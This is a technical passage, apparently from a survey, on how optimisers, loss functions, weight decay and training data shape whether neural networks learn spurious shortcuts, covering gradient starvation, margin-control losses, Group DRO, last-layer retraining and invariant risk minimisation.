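Most research on optimisers aims to make training faster. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers should also design optimisers for the kind of solution they reach. Training reaches only some of the functions that an architecture can represent, and the optimiser helps determine which. For instance, a recurrent network might be able to represent an algorithm but never learn it because the gradient vanishes during training.

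In their first example, Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on three versions of a digit task, one after another. Networks trained with Shampoo, an optimiser that corrects for interactions between weights, forgot less of the earlier versions than those trained with SGD or AdamW, and their internal representations occupied fewer dimensions. The ordinary gradient treats each weight as if the others stayed fixed, so updates overshoot and change parts of the network that the task doesn't need.

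The second example is an optimiser that favours sparse networks, in which most weights are close to zero. Earlier work had achieved this by replacing each weight $\theta$ with a power $\phi^\alpha$ of a new variable, where $\alpha > 1$. For a positive weight, a small gradient step on $\phi$ changes $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\eta\,\alpha^2\,\theta^{\,2(\alpha-1)/\alpha}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

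where $L$ is the loss. Weights near zero hardly move, so the network fits the data with the few that are already large. As Pascanu and colleagues point out, one can leave the network alone and simply scale each step by a power of the weight's size. This slows training down, which they accept as the price of a sparse solution.

Pascanu and colleagues also answer two objections. The first is that researchers could fix the optimiser and work only on the architecture, since rewriting the network can have the same effect as changing the optimiser. They accept the equivalence but reply that some preferences are easier to express in the optimiser, and that the optimiser may be the only thing left to change when someone fine-tunes a large pre-trained model. The second objection is that a system should learn from data instead of from preferences its designers build in. They answer that every optimiser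 already favours some solutions over others, so it is better to know these preferences and choose them.

The experiments in this section support the descriptive half of that position, that optimisers lead to different functions even from the same start and with equal error. The practical half holds up best for properties defined in terms of weights or representations, such as sparsity, because a designer can write them into the update rule. "Classify by shape and not by position" is not a property of that kind. The optimisers compared here respond to the size of a gradient, the number of inputs a feature occupies and the number of pathways it shares. To use an optimiser against a shortcut, a developer has to know how the shortcut compares with the core feature in each of these respects, and with that knowledge they can often change the data instead.

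The choice of optimiser is also narrower in practice than in these small experiments. Dragutinović and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to train large models stably with plain SGD, so its tendency to learn features one at a time cannot be used in large models, where it might help. They found that training parts of a small transformer in a fixed order restored some of the benefit under Muon, but presenting the data in a fixed order did not.

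## Loss function: why a perfect score does not separate the solutions

The loss function is the only component that compares the network's answers with the correct ones. The average loss over $n$ training examples depends on the network $f$ only through the outputs $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)$. Two networks with the same outputs on those examples therefore have the same loss, even if they compute those outputs differently or give different outputs on other inputs.

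*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) discusses a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. A network trained on the book can learn to play chess or to follow the arrows. Both rules give zero loss on the book, but the second fails in a new game because there are no arrows to follow.

The one exception is that two networks can label every training example correctly and still have different losses, because cross-entropy also depends on how confident their predictions are. Proposals for a better loss rely on such differences.

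### A gradient that fades

With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, cross-entropy is a function of the margin $m = y f(x)$ alone:

$$\ell(m) = \log\left(1+e^{-m}\right), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dm} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

The size of the derivative measures how strongly an example drives the margin up. It is 0.5 at a margin of $m = 0$, where the network favours neither class, 0.12 at a margin of 2, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. Because it never reaches zero, the weights keep growing in late training. But an example the network already classifies confidently has almost no influence.

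*Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) describes an example's gradient as the product of its error and the sensitivity of the output to the weights. If the error goes to zero, so does the gradient, even if the example contains a feature that the network has not yet learned.

### Gradient starvation

As a result, once the network has quickly learned one feature, the examples with that feature stop producing much gradient, and too little remains for learning the other features. Pezeshki and colleagues call this gradient starvation. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof about XOR, described in the previous section, depends on the same mechanism.

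In the simplest demonstration, a two-layer network has to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. If the crescents overlap slightly in the horizontal direction, the network uses both coordinates and learns a curved boundary. If a small shift opens a narrow gap between them, the network uses only the horizontal coordinate and learns a nearly straight boundary very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and Adam did not restore the curved boundary.

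The formal definition concerns the network at the end of training. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ and $z_j^*$ the network's final response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

so that strengthening one feature makes the network respond less to the other. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens with cross-entropy when two features of unequal strength are slightly mixed across the examples. The proof treats the network as linear in its weights, which is accurate only for extremely wide networks.

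*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) measures the effect directly in a network that combines images with a second, more informative kind of input. Once the stronger input had reduced the shared loss, the gradient reaching the image-processing part of the network collapsed. An additional loss term prevented this. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) applies the idea to transformers, arguing that features of sentence structure mask features of meaning. However, its proof approximates the loss as quadratic, and under that approximation progress in one direction does not reduce the gradient in another. The proof therefore shows that meaning is learned slowly, but not that learning structure reduces the gradient for learning meaning.

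Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's output:

$$\ell = \log\left(1+e^{-yf(x)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2} f(x)^2$$

They tested it on coloured handwritten digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. The colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but in only 10% of test images. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. The penalised network still used colour. On blank coloured images, the networks trained with and without the penalty both followed the colour and scored 9.4%, but the penalised one was much less confident, so the shape of a digit could outweigh its colour.

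This test favours the method in two ways. First, Pezeshki and colleagues say they chose the strength of the penalty by looking at the test condition. Second, 25% of the dataset's labels are wrong, so shape predicts the training labels less well than colour does. Ignoring colour therefore lowers i.i.d. accuracy, which makes this a structural failure in D'Amour and colleagues' sense. The test doesn't show what happens when the intended solution already fits the training data perfectly.

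### A perfect feature that the model neglects

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied that case. They extended the two-feature example from the previous section with exceptions and noise. Each input is a list of $d = 300$ numbers,

$$x = (Bz,\; y,\; \delta)$$

where the label $y$ again serves as the core feature, the shortcut $z$ now equals $y$ in only 90% of cases and has the strength $B = 10$, and $\delta$ is 298 numbers of random noise. The intended weights, 1 on the core feature and 0 on everything else, classify every example correctly under any conditions.

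Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 such examples with cross-entropy. It classified all of them correctly, and its training loss fell to about $10^{-9}$. On test data in which the shortcut equalled the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was still below 40% after 50,000 passes over the training data. The model classified about 90% of new examples correctly when the shortcut matched the label, but only about 30% when it did not.

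The model had nevertheless fitted about 100 training examples in which the shortcut was wrong. It did so by memorising their noise. To see why training might prefer this to the core feature, recall that gradient descent tends towards the shortest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. The intended weights have a squared length of 1. Now put a weight of $1/B$ on the shortcut and none on the core feature, and set the noise weights to

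$$w_\delta = \frac{2}{d}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{exceptions}} y_i\,\delta_i$$

An ordinary example gets a margin of 1 from the shortcut and almost nothing from the noise, because two random lists of numbers are nearly at right angles when $d$ is large. An exception gets −1 from the shortcut. But the sum contains its own noise, and the product of $\delta_i$ with itself is about $d$, which contributes $+2$. Its margin is therefore also about 1. With $k$ exceptions, the squared length of these weights is roughly

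$$\frac{1}{B^2} + \frac{4k}{d}$$

For $B = 10$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 100$, this is 0.05, a twentieth of the intended solution's value. Chance overlaps between the noise of different examples raise it slightly.

The formula doesn't include the total number of examples. The model uses noise to identify only the exceptions, since the shortcut fits the other examples, so it needs many weights relative to the number of exceptions, not the size of the training set. In the case just given, there could be 20,000 examples and only 10,000 weights. This matters because a common explanation attributes shortcut learning to models having more weights than examples.

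Puli and colleagues proved a formal version of this argument. If fewer than a tenth of the examples are exceptions, $d$ is large enough compared with $k$, and the shortcut is strong enough, the maximum-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature. It then classifies at most half of new exceptions correctly.

The theorem doesn't fully explain the experiment. With about 100 exceptions and 300 inputs, the formula gives 1.34, above the intended solution's 1. The proof's constants also require over 100 million examples for a model with fewer weights than examples, even if only one example is an exception. Proofs often require far more examples than the effect itself does, but the fading gradient may explain more of the experiment's result. Gradient descent learns the strong shortcut first and then fits the exceptions with noise, which leaves hardly any gradient to move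 the weights towards their limit. The amount of noise also matters. In a run with 200 inputs instead of 300, the model still gave the shortcut some weight but classified every test example correctly.

Puli and colleagues have their own objection to the theory of gradient starvation. Its proof assumes that different training examples are nearly orthogonal. In their task, two examples with the same label and the same shortcut are far from orthogonal, because the shortcut alone contributes $B^2 = 100$ to their dot product. Yet spectral decoupling reaches 100% accuracy on this task, so its success needs another explanation.

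### Equal margins

The proposed explanation is that the penalty makes margins equal. Cross-entropy alone always decreases as the margin grows. With the penalty, the loss is lowest at a finite margin, which is the same for every example.

Suppose that all $n$ training examples have exactly the same margin $b$. That gives $n$ linear equations in the $d$ unknown weights:

$$w_z B\,(y_i z_i) + w_y + w_\delta^\top (y_i\delta_i) = b \qquad \text{for } i = 1,\dots,n$$

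The intended solution, $w_y = b$ with all other weights zero, satisfies all the equations. By Puli and colleagues' second theorem, the equations almost surely have no other solution if there are more examples than weights and the shortcut is wrong at least once. Memorised noise fails because it would have to correct the output by exactly the right amount on every example at once, including those that need no correction.

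They tested four losses with this property, which they call margin control. One is spectral decoupling and another penalises the logarithm of the squared output. The other two change cross-entropy so that it rises again beyond a chosen margin. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent for ordinary cross-entropy and spectral decoupling, with the standard deviation in parentheses. Tuning "with groups" means choosing settings such as the learning rate by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set.

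| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, tuned with groups | 72.8 (9.4) | 70.8 (2.4) | 60.1 (0.4) |
| Spectral decoupling, tuned with groups | 81.4 (2.5) | 80.5 (1.4) | 69.9 (1.1) |
| Cross-entropy, tuned without groups | 57.5 (5.8) | 69.1 (2.1) | 60.7 (1.5) |
| Spectral decoupling, tuned without groups | 70.3 (0.3) | 78.7 (1.4) | 67.8 (1.3) |

All four losses beat cross-entropy on all three datasets, with either kind of tuning. Spectral decoupling also did at least as well as two methods that need more compute because they train one model to find the exceptions and another to correct for them.

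Each figure comes from only two runs, and the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. On CelebA, Pezeshki and colleagues reported that spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%. Puli and colleagues report a similar figure for the method, but their cross-entropy baseline is more than 30 points higher than Pezeshki and colleagues'. They found that learning rate and weight decay alone could change that baseline by over 20 points, so careful tuning may account for much of the difference between the two baselines. More generally, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the methods that do best on one benchmark of this kind often do poorly on another.

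The networks in these tests also have far more weights than examples, so the theorem does not cover them. Many different networks can then give every training example the same margin, so something other than the margin must determine which one training produces.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that the preference for large margins is not the only major cause of shortcut learning. They proved that, in a linear model, a very strong output penalty leads to the same decision boundary as squared loss. Squared loss, $(1-m)^2$, already aims for a margin of exactly 1 on every example, but it doesn't remove the shortcut in their setting. They model the data as clusters, with most examples in clusters where the shortcut is right. If the cluster centres are at right angles and have length 1, the size of the weight along a cluster's direction is

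$$|w| = \frac{\pi}{\sigma^2 + \pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the cluster's share of the data and $\sigma^2$ is the variance within clusters. When $\sigma^2 = 1$, a cluster with 90% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 10% gets 0.09. When $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91.

Both results can be right because the data differ. In Puli and colleagues' task, the core feature is a single noiseless input, so a linear model can give every example the same margin. In Lim and colleagues' data, examples vary within each cluster, so no linear model can equalise the margins, and minimising the loss produces a compromise that favours the larger group. Equal margins therefore point to the intended solution only if the model can recover the core feature without noise.

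### When the shortcut has no exceptions

The uniqueness of the solution depends on the shortcut being wrong at least once. If $z_i = y_i$ in every training example, then $y_i z_i = 1$ throughout, and with no weight on the noise, the equations collapse to

$$B w_z + w_y = b$$

As in the two-feature example of the previous section, infinitely many splits of weight between the two features produce the same outputs on all training examples, so cross-entropy, squared loss and every margin-control loss give them the same score. A loss computed from the outputs can amplify the effect of a difference between the features in the training data, but it can't separate the solutions if the data contain no such difference.

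Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, put coloured borders around small photographs of ten kinds of object, with one colour for each kind, and tested the trained networks on photographs without borders. Accuracy fell as exceptions to the colour rule became rarer in the training images. It was 78.2% when the colour was right in half of them, 74.8% when it was right in 80%, 58.5% when it was right in 95%, and 10.2% when it was always right, close to the 10% that guessing would give.

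### Weight decay

A penalty on the weights, unlike a loss that depends only on outputs, can distinguish between networks with identical outputs. However, it selects by the size of the weights, and so favours a strong shortcut, which needs only a small weight. On the line $Bw_z + w_y = 1$, it selects the solution that gradient descent reached in the previous section, $(B, 1)/(B^2+1)$, which gets 99% of its margin from the shortcut when $B = 10$.

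Weight decay can even introduce a shortcut that the data would have excluded. Suppose that the model has to predict a number equal to the core feature, and that a spurious feature has a correlation of $\alpha$ with it. Both have variance 1. With unlimited data and a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared weights, squared loss gives

$$w_{\text{core}} = \frac{1+\lambda-\alpha^2}{(1+\lambda)^2-\alpha^2}, \qquad w_{\text{spurious}} = \frac{\lambda\alpha}{(1+\lambda)^2-\alpha^2}$$

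For $\alpha = 0.9$, the weights are:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Core | Spurious | Spurious relative to core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.88 |

A model that ignores the spurious feature when trained without a penalty on the sum of squared weights will use it once the penalty is added. The penalty spreads the weight over the intended and spurious features because two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large one. A very strong penalty reduces the spurious weight again, but only by shrinking the whole output.

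Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed this kind of model with many inputs and a limited number of noisy examples. In this setting, some penalty improves the i.i.d. test loss because it keeps the model from fitting the noise. They proved that, with enough examples, the penalty that gives the lowest test loss lies in the range where reliance on the spurious feature still grows with the penalty. A developer who tunes weight decay on an i.i.d. test will therefore choose a model that uses the spurious feature.

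Setting the penalty to zero doesn't stop a model with far more weights than examples from relying on a spurious feature. Bombari and Mondelli showed that a wide network with a fixed random first layer behaves like a linear model with a positive penalty, even when its own penalty is zero. In their experiments, a fully trained two-layer network with no penalty also relied on the spurious feature.

Other experiments mostly agree. On Puli and colleagues' linear task, with 800 inputs, the best setting of weight decay raised accuracy to only about 50%, and stronger settings did worse than no weight decay. In Truong and Truong's experiment with borders that indicated the right class 95% of the time, accuracy on borderless photographs was 58% to 69% with the weakest decay, 55% to 58% with moderate decay and 26% to 44% with the strongest. This fits poorly with their theory, in which weight decay gradually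 moves a network away from shortcuts because shortcuts need larger weights.

The main exception is CelebA, where a high learning rate combined with strong weight decay helped. Puli and colleagues attribute this to the combination keeping training unstable enough to stop the margins from growing. The constraint that weight decay imposes also depends on the optimiser. *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2* cites a proof that AdamW, when it converges under certain conditions, leaves no weight larger than $1/\lambda$, rather than limiting the sum of squares.

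More elaborate penalties treat some features differently from others. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) divides the inputs of a linear model into features known to cause the outcome and all the rest, which include both unidentified causes and shortcuts. Most of the penalties applied only to the second group. They removed a shortcut that was correlated only with the known causes, because the model could get the same information from those causes without a penalty. They failed when the shortcut was correlated with the unidentified causes or directly with the outcome. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights ($\ell_1$) could make the problem worse, since it favours using few inputs and one shortcut can replace two causes.

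Hong and colleagues also state that an $\ell_2$ penalty always shrinks the weight on the shortcut. The table above is a counterexample, and in some of their own experiments the penalty increased the model's dependence on the shortcut. The only method that worked on all their artificial datasets divides each feature's penalty by its estimated causal effect, so features with little estimated effect get the largest penalty. They set that estimate to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, which required knowing in advance which feature was the shortcut.

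### Training a second model to disagree

Some methods train several models at once and penalise them for being alike, in the hope that one will use the core feature. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, studied two of these, D-BAT and DivDis. Both need a supply of extra inputs without labels. The models must fit the labelled training data but give different answers on the unlabelled inputs. For two models that assign probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ to the same class, D-BAT adds the penalty

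$$A = -\log\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\big)$$

averaged over the unlabelled inputs. It is zero when the models confidently contradict each other and grows without limit as they come to agree. DivDis asks instead that the answers of one model carry no information about those of the other, which for two balanced classes means agreeing half the time.

The right amount of disagreement depends on the unlabelled inputs. Suppose the first model has learned the shortcut. If the shortcut is wrong on every unlabelled input, a model that always disagrees with it is always right, and D-BAT finds the intended solution. If the shortcut is wrong on half of them, the intended solution disagrees with it on only that half. DivDis then succeeds, while D-BAT disagrees too often and learns the reverse of the shortcut. Benoit and colleagues proved this for a simple two-dimensional task and saw the same pattern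 on images that paired a handwritten digit with a car or a truck. Each method's accuracy fell by up to 30 points away from its best conditions.

If the shortcut also matches the core feature on all the unlabelled inputs, both methods do no better than guessing, because none of those inputs is one where a model should disagree with the shortcut. The penalty lets training use unlabelled inputs that break the correlation, which an ordinary loss cannot do.

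Even with suitable inputs, a second model can disagree with a shortcut in many ways, most of them useless. The network's other biases determine which one it learns. On standard benchmarks, replacing the best combination of architecture and pre-training with the second best lowered scores by up to 20 points, and training more than two models brought no meaningful improvement. Someone also has to choose between the trained models. Benoit and colleagues assumed a perfect choice in their experiments, but in practice choosing requires labelled examples from the new conditions or a person who knows which feature is the right one.

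## Training data: what more data and different data can settle

A loss can separate the intended solution from a shortcut only if the two give different answers on some of the training examples. "More data" can mean more examples from the same distribution, which reduce sampling error (the chance differences between a training set and the distribution behind it). It can also mean examples from a different distribution, on which the intended solution and the shortcut disagree.

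When two rules agree throughout a distribution, no number of examples from it can separate them. A million more stars and moons in their usual quarters would leave the position rule as accurate as the shape rule. If the rules disagree in a share $\varepsilon$ of cases, $N$ examples contain about $\varepsilon N$ conflicts, and the chance of no conflicts is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, this chance is 37% with 1,000 examples and about 1 in 22,000 with 10,000. More of the same data therefore helps at first, because it makes some conflicts almost certain, but it doesn't increase their share of the examples.

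### Changing the rule or memorising the exceptions

A model that uses only the shortcut gets about $\varepsilon N$ training examples wrong. A small model has to change its rule to fit them, but a large model can keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions. It can recognise each one by incidental details, as the linear model in the previous section did with noise.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, worked out when memorising is the cheaper option. They measured cost by the squared length of the weights, which gradient descent tends to keep small. In their linear model, the core feature is noisier than the shortcut. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the exceptions, but a model that uses the core feature has to memorise every example in which noise hides that feature. For a large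 enough model, they proved that

$$\lVert w_{\text{shortcut}}\rVert^2 \le c_1 + c_2\,\varepsilon N, \qquad \lVert w_{\text{core}}\rVert^2 \ge c_3\,N$$

where $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are constants. Both costs grow in proportion to $N$, so doubling the dataset leaves the shortcut as attractive as before. What matters is $\varepsilon$. The full theorem covers cases where fewer than one example in 2,000 is an exception, and there the large model misclassifies at least two thirds of new examples in its worst group. In simulations with 10% exceptions, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5% and the largest models about 55%. When half the examples were exceptions, large models did better than small ones.

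If the core feature has no noise, more of the same data does eventually help. In Puli and colleagues' linear task, memorising $k$ exceptions with $d$ noise inputs adds about $4k/d$ to the squared length of the shortcut's weights, while the intended weights always have a squared length of 1. A model can also mix the two. If a share $s$ of an ordinary example's margin comes from the shortcut and the rest from the core feature, the squared length is about

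$$\frac{s^2}{B^2} + (1-s)^2 + \frac{4s^2k}{d}, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \quad s = \frac{1}{1 + 1/B^2 + 4k/d}$$

The model misclassifies new exceptions as long as $s$ is above one half. With $B = 10$, $d = 10{,}000$ and 1% exceptions, $s$ is 0.95 for 10,000 examples and 0.71 for 100,000, and it reaches one half at roughly 250,000. The approximation is crude at that point, but it shows that the threshold rises in proportion to $d$, so the extra examples do not help if the model grows as fast as the dataset.

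### Waterbirds

The standard test case is Waterbirds, the bird photographs mentioned earlier. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by pasting birds from one collection of photographs onto backgrounds from another. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
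| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A model that classified by background alone would get 240 of these images wrong, or 5%. After ordinary training, a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet classified them all correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% in the worst group. The network had therefore fitted the exceptions in the training data in a way that often failed on new ones.

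Sagawa and colleagues' remedy, Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_w \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_w(x_i), y_i\big)$$

where $g$ is one of the groups and $n_g$ is its size. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high.

This does little for a network that can memorise everything, since no group then has much loss left. On CelebA, the hair-colour task, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with either method. Group DRO worked much better when something prevented the network from fitting every example, as the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds show (in per cent):

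| Setting | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, trained to the end | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Very strong penalty on the weights | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Training stopped early | 6.7 | 86.0 |

A network trained with a strong L2 penalty can't fit every training example. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which small groups hardly affect, so the errors fall mainly on those groups and the penalty lowers worst-group accuracy. Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group, however small it is. Because small groups are also easier to overfit, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding it raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy under the strong penalty from 84.6% to 90.5%.

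With all settings tuned, switching from ordinary training to Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% but lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5%. A developer who chose by i.i.d. score would therefore reject the better model, as in Bombari and Mondelli's analysis of weight decay.

### Throwing data away

A simpler approach is to give every example in a small group a larger fixed weight. On Waterbirds, this brought worst-group accuracy to 88.0%. But on MNLI, where negation words are the shortcut, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

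Fixed weights also lose their effect as models grow. When a linear model can fit all the training data, gradient descent converges to the largest-margin solution whatever positive weights the examples have. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) saw a similar effect in networks trained on weighted CelebA images, where worst-group error rose from 25.6% in the narrowest network to more than 60% in the widest.

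They then discarded images at random until every group was the same size as the smallest. That left 3.4% of CelebA, yet a large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of only 15.1%. It relied on the shortcut less than a network trained on the full dataset because exceptions made up a much larger share of its training images. In the balanced set, the shortcut is wrong half the time, so a network that used it would have to memorise half the images.

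### Features that a network learns but does not use

The 60% on Waterbirds could mean that the network never learned what waterbirds look like, or that it learned this but gave more weight to the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that the second explanation fits better. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, a network with 73.8% worst-group accuracy on the ordinary images reached 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey.

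Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept the classifier's earlier layers and trained a new last layer, which takes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers compute. They trained it on held-out images with equal numbers from each group. This amounts to logistic regression and takes minutes. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%.

Alavi (2026) repeated the comparison in *Peel, Don't Whack*. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent from all three papers, with standard deviations in parentheses.

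| Training | Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 | Kirichenko and colleagues | Alavi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.7 (1.9) | 74.9 (2.4) | 74.1 (1.4) |
| Group DRO | 91.4 (1.1) | – | 86.3 (1.4) |
| Last layer retrained on balanced data | – | 92.9 (0.2) | 92.2 (0.2) |

The baseline varies by 11 points between papers that use the same architecture. Both remedies still gain more than the margin-control losses did, and far more than the one or two points that separated Adam from SGD on this dataset.

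These networks had already learned to recognise many kinds of animal from ImageNet, so they may have learned their bird features before training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pairs of stacked pictures, in which the top picture was a digit that served as the shortcut. When the digit always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%, but a new last layer could still recover the core feature if it was another digit or an item of clothing. If it was a photograph of a car or a truck, a new last layer failed unless the training set contained some examples in which the digit didn't match the label.

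Last-layer retraining failed more clearly in Alavi's experiment with cats and dogs. Each photograph carried four shortcuts (a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating), and each shortcut matched the label 95% of the time. A network trained from scratch had an i.i.d. accuracy of 99.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 0.0%. Retraining its last layer on images with randomised shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to only 19.0%, whereas retraining the whole network raised it to 71.3%. The original network had not learned good enough features of cats and dogs for a new last layer to use. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that on medical data, too, last-layer retraining can help the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

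### Swapping textures

Balancing groups requires some exceptions in the data, and if there are none, someone has to make them. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) did this for texture in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified their picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an Indian elephant, with 63.9% probability. They then made Stylized-ImageNet, a version of the dataset in which style transfer replaces the original textures, so that shape still indicates the label but texture no longer does.

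Kirichenko and colleagues compare several ways of using these images. Shape bias is the percentage of pictures with conflicting shape and texture that a network classifies by shape.

| Training of a ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 21.4 | 76.0 |
| Stylized images only | 81.4 | 60.3 |
| Both | 34.7 | 74.6 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 20.5 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet, then only the last layer on stylized images | 34.0 | 65.1 |

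The same architecture and loss can thus produce a network that classifies mostly by texture or mostly by shape, depending on the data. The shift was large only when the training data contained no ordinary photographs. Adding stylized images to the ordinary photographs raised shape bias by 13 points, and further training on ImageNet undid that gain. The shape-based network was also nearly 16 points less accurate on ordinary photographs, where texture is useful evidence. Retraining the last layer produced only a small part of the possible shift, so texture bias does not come only from how the last layer weights the features.

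### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Real images usually contain several possible shortcuts. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset called UrbanCars to test what happens when developers deal with only one of them. The task is to tell city cars from country cars. The background, such as an alley or a forest road, matches the type of car in 95% of training images. An object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matches in 95%. Only 0.25% of the images have both a mismatched background and a mismatched object.

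The table shows the drop in accuracy from the i.i.d. figure, in percentage points, when one or both cues were wrong. All rows except the first use Group DRO, with groups defined by the shortcuts listed.

| Shortcuts used to form groups | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
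| Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Correcting for the background shortcut more than doubled the damage from a misleading object, and the reverse also held. The same happened with three other methods that use shortcut labels, including last-layer retraining. Discarding images to balance the data avoided this problem when labels for both shortcuts were used, but i.i.d. accuracy fell to 71.1% because so few images have both a misleading background and a misleading object.

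Alavi explains the effect with a linear model. Suppose that the features are independent of one another once the label is known. With unlimited data, logistic regression then gives a feature that is right with probability $p$ a vote of

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and adds up the votes. A core feature that is right 90% of the time gets 2.20, a background that is right 95% of the time gets 2.94, and a watermark that is right 80% of the time gets 1.39. A cue that points to the wrong class counts as negative. Randomising the watermark in the training images sets its vote to zero. When the core feature points to the correct class, the totals are:

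| Background | Watermark | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 6.53 | 5.14 |
| Right | Wrong | 3.76 | 5.14 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.64 | −0.75 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −2.13 | −0.75 |

The third row changes from correct to incorrect because the core feature outweighs the background only when the watermark is added to it. But the lowest total rises, and Alavi proves that in this model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy. The results on UrbanCars fit this prediction. In all eight of Li and colleagues' tests with labels for only one shortcut, accuracy improved on images where both cues were wrong.

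Alavi found the same pattern in Waterbirds photographs with an added watermark. Randomising the background in training raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising both the background and the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Li and colleagues noticed that many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to test images raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons by 30 percentage points and greatly reduced its overall accuracy. After they retrained its last layer with texture-swapped images, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points. But the ImageNet test has only 50 images of cartons, so the difference between the two results is three images.

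### Learning from several environments

Naming and editing each shortcut is laborious. A more ambitious approach uses data from several environments, such as different hospitals, in the hope that shortcuts vary between them and the core feature does not. Ordinary training pools the data and discards the record of which environment each example came from. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a way to use that record in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019).

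The coloured digits of the previous section show the idea. Shape agrees with the label in 75% of images throughout, while colour agrees in 90% of one environment and 80% of another. By the voting formula, the best vote for shape is 1.10 in both environments, but the best vote for colour is 2.20 in one and 1.39 in the other. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features $\Phi$ on which a single classifier $\beta$ is the best possible in every environment at once:

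$$\min_{\Phi,\beta} \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} R^e(\Phi,\beta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \beta \text{ minimising } R^e(\Phi,\cdot) \text{ for every } e$$

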